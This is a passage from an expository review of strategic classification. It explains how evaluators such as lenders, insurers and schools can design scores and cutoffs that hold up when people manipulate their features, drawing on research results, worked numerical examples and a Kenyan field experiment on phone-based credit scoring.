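The committed slope and the lottery both require the evaluator to know how gaming ability is distributed. An evaluator who doesn't know this faces a further source of error, which is easiest to see when all agents have the same reach but the evaluator doesn't know what it is.

Suppose everyone on the 0–10 scale has the same unknown reach, between 0 and 2. A cutoff at 6 classifies everyone correctly if the reach is 0 but misclassifies 20% of agents if it is 2. A cutoff at 8 does the reverse, and a cutoff at 7 misclassifies at most 10% whatever the reach. This resembles the example with movers and non-movers, but here the evaluator can eliminate the error once it learns the reach. If agents differ, learning the distribution of gaming ability helps the evaluator choose a better rule but doesn't show which agents have gamed.

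Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study an evaluator that must choose a linear pass–fail rule once, without trying out earlier versions, as a financial regulator might. They prove that for any two different cost functions in a broad family based on distance, there is a population that the evaluator could classify perfectly if it knew which function applied. If it assumes the wrong function, a rule that would be perfect under that function may do no better than guessing.

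That population is a worst case. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider a milder one, in which qualified and unqualified agents form two equal-sized groups with bell-shaped distributions. If the centre of each group lies two standard deviations from the boundary between them, an evaluator who knows the true costs is right 97.7% of the time. Under their formula, if the evaluator's estimate of how far agents can move is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the error rate rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. It rises by 5.7 points if the estimate is off by one standard deviation, and by 23 points if it is off by two.

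Mistakes about cost matter most for features that are easy to change, because an agent's reach is the value of passing divided by the cost per unit of change. If passing is worth 2 and a unit costs 1, an evaluator who assumes a cost of 1.1 expects a reach of 1.8 instead of 2. If a unit costs 0.2 and the evaluator assumes 0.3, it expects a reach of 6.7 instead of 10. Mistakes about many features also add up, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give examples in which the extra error approaches 50 percentage points as the number of features grows.

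If the evaluator sets a strict rule on the assumption that manipulation is very easy, the rule can shut out qualified agents. Some qualified agents need to manipulate to pass, and they will fail if manipulation is harder than the evaluator assumed. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead specify a range of plausible manipulation costs and look for the rule that minimises the worst-case error over that range. Their algorithm minimises a smoother substitute for the error rate, which is too hard to minimise directly. The algorithm also penalises rules according to how much an agent could raise its score by gaming, so a large weight on an easily manipulated feature attracts a larger penalty.

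This method protects an evaluator only if the true costs lie within the range the evaluator chose, and a wider range usually means a more cautious rule. An evaluator who can risk experimenting can instead publish a series of rules and learn the costs from agents' responses. That may be acceptable for a spam filter but not for vaccination policy, where one bad round could do serious harm.

### Estimating gaming ability

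An evaluator can also try to find out which agents manipulate most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) models US health insurers that, as in Medicare Advantage, earn more by reporting more diagnoses. False or exaggerated diagnoses cost taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. Each insurer has a deterrence parameter, which is high if the insurer is reluctant to game.

An auditor can't infer this parameter from reports alone, because a high rate of diagnosis may mean heavy gaming or sick patients. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the first insurer reports that 10% of its patients have a condition when 5% do, and the second reports 14% when 12% do. An auditor who looks only at reports would suspect the second insurer, although it adds false diagnoses for 2% of its patients and the first does so for 5%.

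Chang and colleagues prove that the evaluator can still rank insurers by comparing what they report for similar patients. This works only if the data record every difference in health that affects both diagnoses and the choice of insurer, and if any remaining gap in reports is due to gaming. In a simulation with 20 agents where these conditions held, auditing the seven ranked most aggressive caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard outlier-detection method.

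They also tried the method on records of 37,893 Medicare patients, treating each US state as an agent. States that ranked higher for gaming tended to have more for-profit healthcare providers, as one might expect, but the correlations were weak (0.29 at most) and most were not statistically significant. Differences in the quality of care could also explain the correlations.

A ranking helps an evaluator decide whom to audit, but not how far to lower a slope. For that, the evaluator needs to know how widely gaming ability varies, which it can estimate by comparing the variance of reports before and after it published the score. In the linear example with a slope of 1, the variance rises from 1 to 2, and the increase equals the variance of u. This assumes that true values have not changed and are uncorrelated with gaming ability.

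Relative costs also spread reports out, even if all agents are equally good at gaming, so the evaluator should check outcomes as well as the spread. A feature's correlation with the outcome stays the same if everyone inflates the feature by the same percentage, but usually falls if agents differ in gaming ability. In the linear example, the share of the variation in x that the reports can explain drops from 100% to 50%.

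## Choosing what the evaluator should optimise

The corrections so far are meant to make a score more accurate. Hennessy and Goodhart measure accuracy by squared prediction error, while Hardt and colleagues use the share of correct decisions. Neither measure includes what agents spend on gaming. Both models also assume that gaming never makes anyone better qualified and that agents know the rule. An evaluator who rejects any of these assumptions may need a different rule.

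### Squared error and correct decisions

A badly biased score can still lead to the right decision in every case. On the 0–10 scale, the linear score led everyone to inflate by 2, which gives a mean squared error of 4. Suppose a university pays grants in proportion to this score and then, without warning, offers an honours course to everyone who scored 8 or more. If the course suits people with true values of at least 6, every offer is correct.

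The reverse happens with the published cutoff at 6. Each extra unit costs 1, so agents with true values between 4 and 6 raise their reports to 6 and pass. As estimates of true values, the reports have a mean squared error of only 0.27, but 20% of the decisions are wrong. A cutoff at 8 gives the same mean squared error with no wrong decisions, so an evaluator who looked only at squared error would see no difference between them.

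Squared error measures the size of a mistake but not whether it carries someone across the pass mark, so it suits payments and interest rates, where a larger error does more damage. The share of correct decisions suits a single yes-or-no decision, but it ignores how large a mistake is, so accepting an agent at 5.9 counts the same as accepting one at 0. A lender who approves and prices loans needs to check both measures.

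### Why the evaluator's penalty is too weak

Under quadratic absolute costs, each agent in Hennessy and Goodhart's model spends Σβ̂ⱼ²/(2c) on manipulation. This spending doesn't affect the evaluator's accuracy, because the lower intercept has already corrected for it. The evaluator therefore chooses the Ridge penalty λ* that minimises expected prediction error E(λ), which means that

E′(λ*) = 0

Now consider a planner who also cares about the agents. Let T(λ) be the sum of squared slopes under penalty λ, and let w be the weight the planner gives to agents' costs. The planner minimises

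E(λ) + w·T(λ)/(2c)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the planner's penalty λ**:

E′(λ**) = −w·T′(λ**)/(2c) > 0

A heavier penalty shrinks the slopes, so T′ is negative and the right-hand side is positive. Prediction error is therefore already rising at λ**, so λ** is larger than λ*. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that error is convex in λ, but the argument only needs error to fall until λ* and rise afterwards. Raising the penalty slightly above λ* barely reduces accuracy, but it saves agents an amount proportional to the increase.

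Suppose the true slopes are 2 and 1, c is 4, and the features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The evaluator has 100 records, and the noise variance is 50. The evaluator's best penalty is then 20. The planner's best penalty is 35 if it considers one point of agents' costs as bad as one squared point of error.

| Penalty λ | Error from misestimated slopes | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
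| 20 (evaluator) | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 35 (planner) | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The heavier penalty saves each agent about twice as much as it adds to the error. The size of the change depends on w, a value judgement that cannot be determined from data.

### Averaging two models

Evaluators often average several models to make predictions more stable. They may fit the same method to different random samples of the data (bagging) or combine different methods, such as Ridge and Lasso. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the slopes.

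Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging also reduces manipulation costs. Take two models with slopes β̂ⱼ and β̃ⱼ, and suppose both have the same sum of squared slopes, so that agents would spend the same under either. For any two numbers, the average of their squares exceeds the square of their average by a quarter of the squared difference between them. Applying this to each pair of slopes gives the saving per agent:

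saving = (1/4) · (1/(2c)) · Σ(β̂ⱼ − β̃ⱼ)²

The saving therefore grows with the distance between the models. Suppose c is 4, one model has a slope of 2 on the first feature only, and the other has a slope of 2 on the second feature only. Either model alone costs each agent 2²/8 = 0.5. Their average has a slope of 1 on each feature and costs 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. Halving a slope cuts the cost for that feature to a quarter, but agents now game two features instead of one, so the total cost halves.

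The same halving occurs whenever the two models share no features. This can easily happen with Lasso, which drops features, but almost never with Ridge. Hennessy and Goodhart call this halving the largest feasible saving. Slopes of opposite signs would save more, but two reasonable models of the same outcome seldom disagree that much. The halving also depends on costs being quadratic (γ = 2). If γ is 3, averaging models that share no features saves only about 29%.

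### The burden of a higher cutoff

With a pass mark, protecting accuracy can shift the burden of gaming onto qualified people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this with the social burden, which counts the cost each qualified agent would have to incur to be accepted, even if acceptance would not be worth that cost.

They assume that agents can worsen their apparent chance of being qualified for free and that improving it costs more the further they go. Any rule then works like a single cutoff on that chance. As the evaluator raises the cutoff from the naive level, accuracy rises to a maximum at the anti-gaming cutoff and then falls. The social burden never falls, and Milli and colleagues prove that any gain in accuracy over the naive cutoff also increases it. On the 0–10 scale:

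| Cutoff | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 0 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.125 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.125 |

Raising the cutoff from 7 to 8 adds as much accuracy as raising it from 6 to 7, but three times as much burden. An evaluator who considers one wrong decision as bad as one unit of cost to a qualified agent would choose 7. Cutoffs above 8 reduce accuracy and increase burden. Every cutoff from 7 to 8 is a fixed-point rule in this example, so an evaluator who retrains may impose a lower burden than one who commits to the most accurate rule.

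How two cutoffs compare depends on whose costs the evaluator counts. Agents spend the same total under a cutoff at 6 as under one at 8, but the spenders are unqualified agents between 4 and 6 in the first case and qualified agents between 6 and 8 in the second. A planner who counts everyone's spending, as Hennessy and Goodhart's does, would find the two cutoffs equally costly. Milli and colleagues leave out unqualified agents partly because acceptance can harm them, as when someone gets a loan they can't repay.

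They give the example of an aid organisation that uses a model to distribute help after a disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their features, which favours a low cutoff. But false claims use up scarce resources, so the organisation should choose a cutoff between the naive and anti-gaming ones. If agents need time to learn how a rule works, the evaluator can start with the naive cutoff and raise it gradually.

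#### Who carries the burden

Suppose two groups have the same true values, but each extra unit costs members of one group twice as much. Their burden is twice as high at every cutoff. The gap in burden between the groups is 0 at a cutoff of 6, 0.125 at 7 and 0.5 at 8. At 8, the cost prevents the disadvantaged group's qualified members between 6 and 7 from passing at all, as in Hu and colleagues' model.

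A gap can also arise when everyone faces the same costs, if qualified members of one group tend to have worse features. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed that each extra point cost everyone the same and calculated the burden at different cutoffs. Raising the cutoff widened the gap at every cost they tried. Because the costs were assumed, the calculation can't show how large the gap is in practice.

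*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal acceptance rates don't guarantee equal burdens. Suppose a cutoff accepts three-quarters of each group's qualified members without any change in their scores, and the rest fall short by 0.5 in one group and by 2 in the other. If raising a score costs 1 per unit, the average burdens on qualified members are 0.125 and 0.5. An evaluator concerned about fairness therefore has to measure how far rejected qualified applicants fall short, as well as how many there are.

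### When effort improves the outcome

Families may read the books they buy, and applicants may learn something from test preparation. If so, a correction designed for pure gaming can introduce a new error.

In the school example, each family buys 50 books and its predicted mark rises by 10. If reading a book raises the true mark by 0.2, the predictions are right and there is no Goodhart bias. A school that had subtracted 10 marks in advance would predict 10 too low. If each book adds only 0.1, the bias is 5, and subtracting 10 makes predictions 5 too low. In general, with quadratic absolute costs, a clean-data slope of β and a true effect of κ per unit, the bias is

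(β − κ)β/c

The school might want to raise marks as well as predict them. A steeper slope would encourage families to buy and read more books, but it would exaggerate the differences between families. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) separates three objectives: improving agents' outcomes, reducing prediction error and accurately estimating what causes the outcome. Retraining may not even reduce prediction error. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) notes that in some settings a fixed-point rule has the largest possible prediction error.

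#### A cutoff when agents can improve

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study pass–fail rules when effort can change whether someone is qualified. In their model, people who improve their features become as likely to be qualified as people who already had those features. The evaluator wants its decisions to match whether people are qualified after they have changed their features.

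For example, suppose the chance of being qualified follows a logistic curve, rising from 12% at a true value of 4 to 50% at 6 and 88% at 8. Agents can again move up by at most 2. The naive cutoff is 6 and the anti-gaming cutoff is 8.

| Cutoff | Wrong decisions if agents only game | Wrong decisions if effort is real | Extra qualified agents if effort is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.3% | 18.0% | 4.3% of all agents |
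| 6.7 | 17.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| 7.7 | 13.9% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 13.7% | 10.4% | 3.3% |

If effort produces real improvement, the most accurate cutoff is about 7.7, slightly below the anti-gaming cutoff. An evaluator who wants as many people as possible to become qualified should lower it to about 6.7. More people who still have much to gain can reach a lower cutoff, but if it is too low, they stop improving too early.

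Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with one feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the naive and anti-gaming ones, and that the best anti-gaming rule is at least as accurate as the best naive rule when effort is real. Under the naive rule, some agents improve only until they have a 50% chance of being qualified, so half of those acceptances are wrong. The anti-gaming rule rejects these agents, who stay where they were with a chance below 50%, so fewer than half of those rejections are wrong. It also leads some of the agents whom both rules accept to improve further. An evaluator who only wants accuracy and doesn't know whether effort is real can therefore safely begin with the anti-gaming rule.

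In simulations on US census income data, a classifier trained the ordinary way was wrong 40.6% of the time, one trained to anticipate only gaming 19.5%, and one trained to anticipate both gaming and improvement 6.4%. The guarantee covers the best rule of each kind, though, and a trained rule may do worse. On law school data, the classifier that anticipated only gaming was wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 5% for the ordinary one.

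All these results assume that a past correlation still holds when people change their features deliberately. In the example of books at home, buying 50 books would have to make a child like one who grew up with 50 more books. An evaluator needs evidence of cause and effect, such as a trial that gives books to some families and not others, before lowering an anti-gaming cutoff on these grounds.

Many scores mix features people can only fake with ones they can truly improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* considers agents who can do both. Its objective is to accept as many qualified agents and as few unqualified ones as possible, rather than to maximise total improvement.

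### Publishing or hiding the rule

Many evaluators, including credit-scoring companies, keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can make decisions less accurate. It defines the price of opacity as the error rate when agents have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it.

An evaluator that adopts an anti-gaming rule and then hides it risks large errors. A cutoff at 8 works only if qualified agents between 6 and 8 move up to it. If everyone believes the cutoff is 7.9, those agents stop at 7.9 or stay just below 8, and the evaluator rejects them all. This mistake of 0.1 raises the error rate from 0% to 20%. If everyone believes the cutoff is 8.1, only agents between 6 and 6.1 give up, and the error rate is 1%.

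Ghalme and colleagues prove that every agent whose result changes because of secrecy would pass under the published rule but fails under the secret one. Secrecy therefore lowers accuracy if most of these agents are qualified. Accuracy is certain to fall if their share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate, because fewer than half of them could then have been wrongly accepted under that rule.

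Secrecy can help a naive rule for the same reason. With a cutoff at 6, agents who believe it is 5.9 stop short and fail. All of them are unqualified, so accuracy rises from 80% to 100%.

#### How large the price can be

In one simulation, Ghalme and colleagues used a bell-shaped population in which nearly every qualified agent had to move to pass. Each agent estimated the rule from examples of other people's results. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when agents saw only a few examples, and still by about 30 points when they saw 100 or more.

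The loss of accuracy was smaller in a simulation based on 20,222 loans from the lending platform Prosper, at about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples and about 4 when they saw 4,096. People with few contacts on the platform would suffer most because they would have fewer examples to learn from. One simulated applicant would have qualified without changing anything, but drew the wrong conclusion from friends' rejections, changed the application and was rejected.

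In the main simulations, agents aim exactly at the cutoff they estimate. Real applicants who know they are guessing might aim higher to be safe, and the example with 7.9 and 8.1 suggests that this would greatly reduce the price.

Hiding the rule may also cause mistakes when an evaluator keeps changing it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies agents who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. In the worst case, the longer agents remember old rules, the more mistakes the evaluator makes. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about ten.

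For scores that predict a number, however, Björkegren and colleagues found in a field experiment that disclosing the formula reduced predictive performance by an average of 23% for standard methods and by about 8% for their method that anticipated manipulation. One likely reason this differs from classification is that a linear score has no cutoff for people to miss, so not knowing the formula mainly reduces gaming. But an evaluator who hides the formula shouldn't also lower the intercept to correct for gaming. If the school subtracts 10 marks for books that nobody knew to buy, its predictions are 10 marks too low.

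#### Leaks and partial disclosure

Secrecy protects a rule only until outsiders work it out, which Hardt and colleagues warned they can often do from its decisions. Volunteers in Germany have pooled their data to try to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit score. In simulations in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), agents who shared 100 results could game a fixed secret rule as well as if the evaluator had published it. Choosing at random among several rules gave more lasting protection, because even agents who knew all the rules couldn't tell which one they would face.

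An evaluator can also disclose partial information about its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the evaluator publishes several possible rules and secretly chooses one. For instance, an employer might announce that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Cautious agents change their features only if they can satisfy every published rule. This deters candidates who could have prepared for one topic but not both.

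Hikri and Rosenfeld designed artificial data to show what ambiguity can do. On these data, a standard anti-gaming rule was right 88.4% of the time, and accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. The gain depends on agents preparing for the worst case. Adding rules to a fixed list can only increase the social burden. In another simulation, where the evaluator redesigned its rules each time the list grew, the burden first fell and then rose moderately. Keeping only the cutoff vague has a much smaller effect, equivalent to making manipulation harder.

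## Testing the predictions on people

Most of the results so far come from calculations or simulations in which agents respond perfectly to the rule or to their best guess at it. Real people misread rules, lack full control over their features or ignore the score. An evaluator can find out which model describes people's behavior by comparing reports and outcomes from before and after publishing the rule.

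### What to look for in the data

For a linear score, the most useful check is to wait for the outcomes and regress them on the predictions. On clean data, an unpenalised regression gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. What happens after publication depends on how people responded:

| Response to a naive linear score | Reports | Regression of outcomes on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone games equally, at an absolute cost | shift up together, ranks intact | slope 1, intercept below 0, same fit as before |
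| Gaming ability differs | spread out, ranks change | slope usually below 1, weaker fit |
| Effort improves the outcome as much as the clean data suggest | shift up | slope 1, intercept 0 |

The intercept would be −2 in the earlier example where everyone inflated by 2, and the slope would be 0.5 in the one where gaming ability varied as much as true values. An evaluator who has the same people's features from before and after can also check whether their order changed. But a lender sees repayment only from the borrowers it accepted, so it can run the regression only on them.

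For a pass mark, the evaluator should count the reports just below and just above it. Suppose 1,000 agents are spread evenly over the 0–10 scale, and the evaluator publishes a pass mark of 8. Before publication, about 50 agents report in the half-unit below 8 and about 50 in the half-unit above. If all agents have a reach of 2 and respond exactly, the counts become 0 and 250. If half of the agents cannot move, the counts become 25 and 150.

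An evaluator without earlier data can estimate the normal counts by fitting a smooth curve to the reports further from the cutoff. The evaluator should also look for spikes at other round numbers, because people often round their answers for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. As a second check, the evaluator can compare outcomes. The agents who moved to 8 have true values between 6 and 8, so they should do worse on average than those who report slightly more than 8.

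### Why exact responses produce a jump

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) treats the spike and the gap as a weakness of the standard model. Microfoundations are assumptions about individuals from which economists derive a population's behaviour. An agent who knows the cutoff and responds exactly either moves just to the cutoff or doesn't move. If anyone moves, the distribution of reports must have a sudden jump, even if true values are spread smoothly.

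Unequal costs don't remove the jump, because they affect which agents move but not where those agents stop. Assuming that agents respond only approximately doesn't help much either. Some will then go further than they need to, which blurs the spike, but the gap below the cutoff remains because a near miss gains nothing, so nobody who moves will stop short.

Jagadeesan and colleagues compare this prediction with three real cutoffs:

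- **Credit scores.** FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and in 2003 lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan. A dataset from that year shows a smooth distribution with no visible jump at 620.
- **Restaurant ratings.** Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, and an extra half star can bring in many customers. Restaurants could buy just enough fake reviews to get over a rounding threshold, but Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump at the thresholds.
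- **School exams.** Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks while teachers controlled the grading, because teachers raised the marks of students who had narrowly failed. Dee and colleagues found that the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

The exams are the most informative case. The pass marks mattered to students both before and after the reform, but students cannot aim for an exact score. Only the teachers could see a paper's score and add the point it needed to pass. The standard model described the teachers well because they knew the rule and could set the final number themselves.

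The other two cases are weaker evidence. As Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use different cutoffs and look at more than the credit score. Borrowers also don't know exactly how many points a given action will add. After a restaurant buys fake reviews, genuine customers can still move its average. A smooth distribution therefore shows that people didn't stop exactly at the cutoff, but they may still have gamed the score. To find out, an evaluator would need to check whether the score had become worse at predicting repayment or food quality.

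None of this counts against Hennessy and Goodhart's model. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the jump arises because a pass–fail reward changes suddenly at the cutoff, which doesn't happen in regression. They cite a note by Hennessy and Goodhart on this difference.

### When a few agents do not respond

The standard model's predictions about retraining are also fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a single feature, where a higher value always means a higher chance of being qualified. If everyone responds exactly, at least one cutoff is a fixed-point rule, meaning it is optimal for the data it produces. If some randomly chosen agents never respond, however few, no such cutoff exists, and retraining swings between the naive cutoff and a higher one.

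For example, suppose everyone on the 0–10 scale has a reach of 2 and responds exactly. Any cutoff from 7 to 8 is then a fixed-point rule. With a cutoff at 7.5, nobody reports a value between 5.5 and 7.5, so the evaluator sees nothing to gain from lowering it. Now suppose that 1% of agents never respond. Those between 6 and 7.5 are qualified but rejected, and nobody else is in that range in the latest data. The evaluator concludes that it can lower the cutoff to 6 and accept them without accepting anyone unqualified.

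Once the evaluator lowers the cutoff to 6, unqualified agents move up to 6. The evaluator raises the cutoff slightly to exclude them, they follow, and this repeats until the cutoff is just under 7. Dropping back to 6 then looks better again. The error rate swings between about 20% and 10%, although a fixed cutoff at 8 would misclassify only 0.2% of agents.

A linear score is less fragile. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which retraining always settles on a single fixed point. The measure of error must be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and vary smoothly with the data, and the population must not react too strongly to small changes in the rule. Squared error can meet these conditions, but the number of wrong decisions cannot, because it changes in jumps. Retraining settled in the earlier example of a linear score with unequal agents.

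### Why the standard cutoff is so high

The third objection concerns the cutoff that an evaluator would commit to. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider every model of behaviour that meets two conditions: nobody puts more into gaming than passing is worth to them, and nobody who passes under one cutoff would fail under a lower one. They prove, under mild further assumptions, that exact response leads to the highest optimal cutoff of all these models, and therefore to the highest social burden.

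An evaluator who assumes exact response expects every unqualified agent within reach of the cutoff to cross it. On the 0–10 scale, this evaluator therefore chooses a cutoff of 8, which has a social burden of 0.5. If only 10% of agents respond, that cutoff wrongly rejects 18% of the population, while a cutoff of 6 wrongly accepts only 2% and has no social burden.

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that an evaluator choosing among plausible models shouldn't pick the one that burdens people most. But a lower cutoff also carries a risk: if agents do respond exactly, a cutoff at 6 wrongly accepts 20% of the population. The proof is a good reason for evaluators to measure how people respond, but it doesn't establish what those responses will be.

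### Noisy response

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy response model, each agent perceives the rule with a random error and responds exactly to the version it perceives. The perceived versions follow a bell curve centred on the true rule, with standard deviation σ. Because agents aim at slightly different points, the spike spreads out and the gap fills in. The distribution of reports then changes smoothly as the evaluator moves the cutoff. This smoothness guarantees that at least one cutoff is better than its close neighbours on the data it produces, even if some agents don't respond.

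Noise can change the best cutoff a great deal. Suppose σ is 0.5 on the 0–10 scale:

| Cutoff | Errors if agents respond exactly | Errors under noisy response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 8.0% |
| 7 | 10% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 0% | 12.0% |

With a cutoff at 8, half of the qualified agents between 6 and 8 now underestimate the cutoff and fall short, and some of the others think it is out of reach. With a cutoff at 6, the same mistakes keep out more than half of the unqualified agents who would otherwise cross it. In simulations with two groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution, Jagadeesan and colleagues likewise found that the best cutoff and its social burden fell as σ rose.

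The model probably overestimates how many people fall short. It assumes that no one leaves a safety margin, so half of the agents who need to move underestimate the cutoff and fail, however small σ is. An evaluator who sees more people just above the cutoff than just below it should therefore be wary of lowering it as far as noisy response implies.

One advantage of noisy response is that the evaluator can estimate it without testing rules on the whole population. The evaluator can ask a random sample of people what they think the rule is, use the variation in their answers to estimate σ, and measure manipulation costs separately. The evaluator only needs to study people close enough to a plausible cutoff to cross it, since nobody else's response would change a decision.

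### Mistakes that do not average out

Under noisy response, people are assumed to be right about the rule on average. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who consistently misjudge how much each feature counts. In its user study, participants saw how a model weighted several features and decided how to spend a limited budget on improving them. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. These mistakes grew when the model had more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some participants spent too much of the budget on whichever feature started lowest.

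Such mistakes affect people differently even when their scores are the same. Suppose a rule weights the first feature 0.8 and the second 0.2, with a pass mark of 6, but people think the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The cost of changing the features is the square of the distance moved.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 4 and 9 | 6 and 1 |
| True score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Score the person believes they have | 6.0 | 4.0 |
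| Response | none | raises features by 2.3 and 1.5 |
| Score after responding | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Both need one more point to pass. Person A thinks no change is necessary and fails. Person B either overshoots, paying about five times what passing would have cost with the right weights, or gives up if passing isn't worth that much.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that clumsy gaming can either help or harm the evaluator, depending on who makes which mistake. If qualified applicants tend to resemble person A and unqualified ones person B, the evaluator rejects the first group and accepts the second. In that case, the evaluator would be better off if everyone understood the rule and gamed it well.

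To detect this problem, the evaluator would have to ask qualified and unqualified people what they believe about each weight and compare the two groups' answers. Asking them where they think the cutoff is would not reveal it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Evidence on linear scores comes from an experiment by Björkegren and colleagues. They measured manipulation costs, used them to design rules and tested those rules on people with money at stake. They modelled the experiment on digital credit apps, which decide how much to lend by analysing how someone uses their phone. People game these apps. In a case Bloomberg reported in 2015, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

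The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use. Each week the participants received a new offer on their phones. The offers were of three kinds:

- **Flat payment.** Participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, which provided clean data.
- **Reward for one behaviour.** The app might offer 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the amount at random, which allowed them to estimate manipulation costs.
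- **Reward for a prediction.** Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income, for example. Some saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings, while others saw only what the app was trying to guess.

For the third kind, the researchers randomly assigned either a naive Lasso rule or a manipulation-aware rule fitted by simulating how people would respond. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that its formula would fit on a small screen.

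#### What manipulation cost

Björkegren and colleagues assumed quadratic absolute costs, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model with γ = 2. The predicted change in a behaviour is therefore the reward per action divided by the cost parameter c.

| Behaviour | c (cents per action squared) | Predicted weekly change for a reward of 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Sending texts | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Receiving texts | 0.037 | 27 more |
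| Making calls | 0.48 | 2.1 more |
| Receiving calls | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Receiving texts from different people | 6.04 | 0.2 more |

These differences make sense because texts are cheap, calls cost more, and getting many different people to text you takes their cooperation. Complicated measures were even harder to change. For example, c was about 20,000 for the average length of evening calls, measured in seconds.

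The quadratic form fit the data reasonably well. Björkegren and colleagues found that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although the few participants who faced penalties reacted less to them. Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely, so they left them out of the final cost estimates.

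Gaming ability also differed between people. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills could change their behaviour about 9% more easily than the rest, but observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

#### How people responded to the formulas

The naive rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule cut the deduction for sending texts to about a quarter. It also used texts sent or received in the evening, which were harder to manipulate, instead of all texts received.

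The estimated costs imply that someone who knew the naive formula would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make about one more call. Participants who saw it sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls on average, with standard errors of 11 and 13. The results fit the prediction but are too imprecise to rule out no response.

Across all the formulas, people who could see the rule moved in the direction it rewarded about 75% of the time. Those who had to guess did so 38.5% of the time, so they usually moved the wrong way. Responses were noisy even when people knew the formula. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the experiment as evidence that people both overshoot and undershoot a decision boundary, but the experiment had no such boundary because payments rose smoothly with the score.

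#### How well the rules predicted

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) over all the characteristics the app tried to predict, which also included intelligence test scores, marital status and technical skills.

| | Naive rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, predicted error | $7.78 | $4.02 |
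| Rule disclosed, actual error | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11% lower than the naive rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

The 11% may overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, and these are probably the ones where gaming does the most damage. They also found mistakes in their cost calculations after the experiment had begun, but the rules they deployed were close to the corrected ones, and they estimate that the median rule achieved 90% of the possible improvement. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error in every row does not come from gaming.

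#### A common shift or unequal ability?

The cost estimates also show which kind of gaming matters more here. If everyone had the baseline gaming ability, Hennessy and Goodhart's formula would give the naive income rule a Goodhart bias of

0.625²/0.48 + 0.395²/0.035 + 0.065²/0.037 ≈ 5 cents

A common shift of 5 cents would be too small to notice next to a typical error of $3.57. Yet Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that disclosure would raise the error to $3.70. That rise requires a root-mean-square gaming ability about 18 times the baseline. Since gaming ability at the 90th percentile was only twice that at the 10th, nearly all of the predicted increase must come from a few people who can game far more easily than everyone else.

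The researchers tested this by comparing how well different models ranked the deployed rules from most to least accurate. A model without gaming ranked the hidden rules well and the disclosed rules poorly. A model that included gaming but not the unexplained differences in ability did little better. A model that included both ranked the disclosed rules almost as well as the no-gaming model had ranked the hidden ones.

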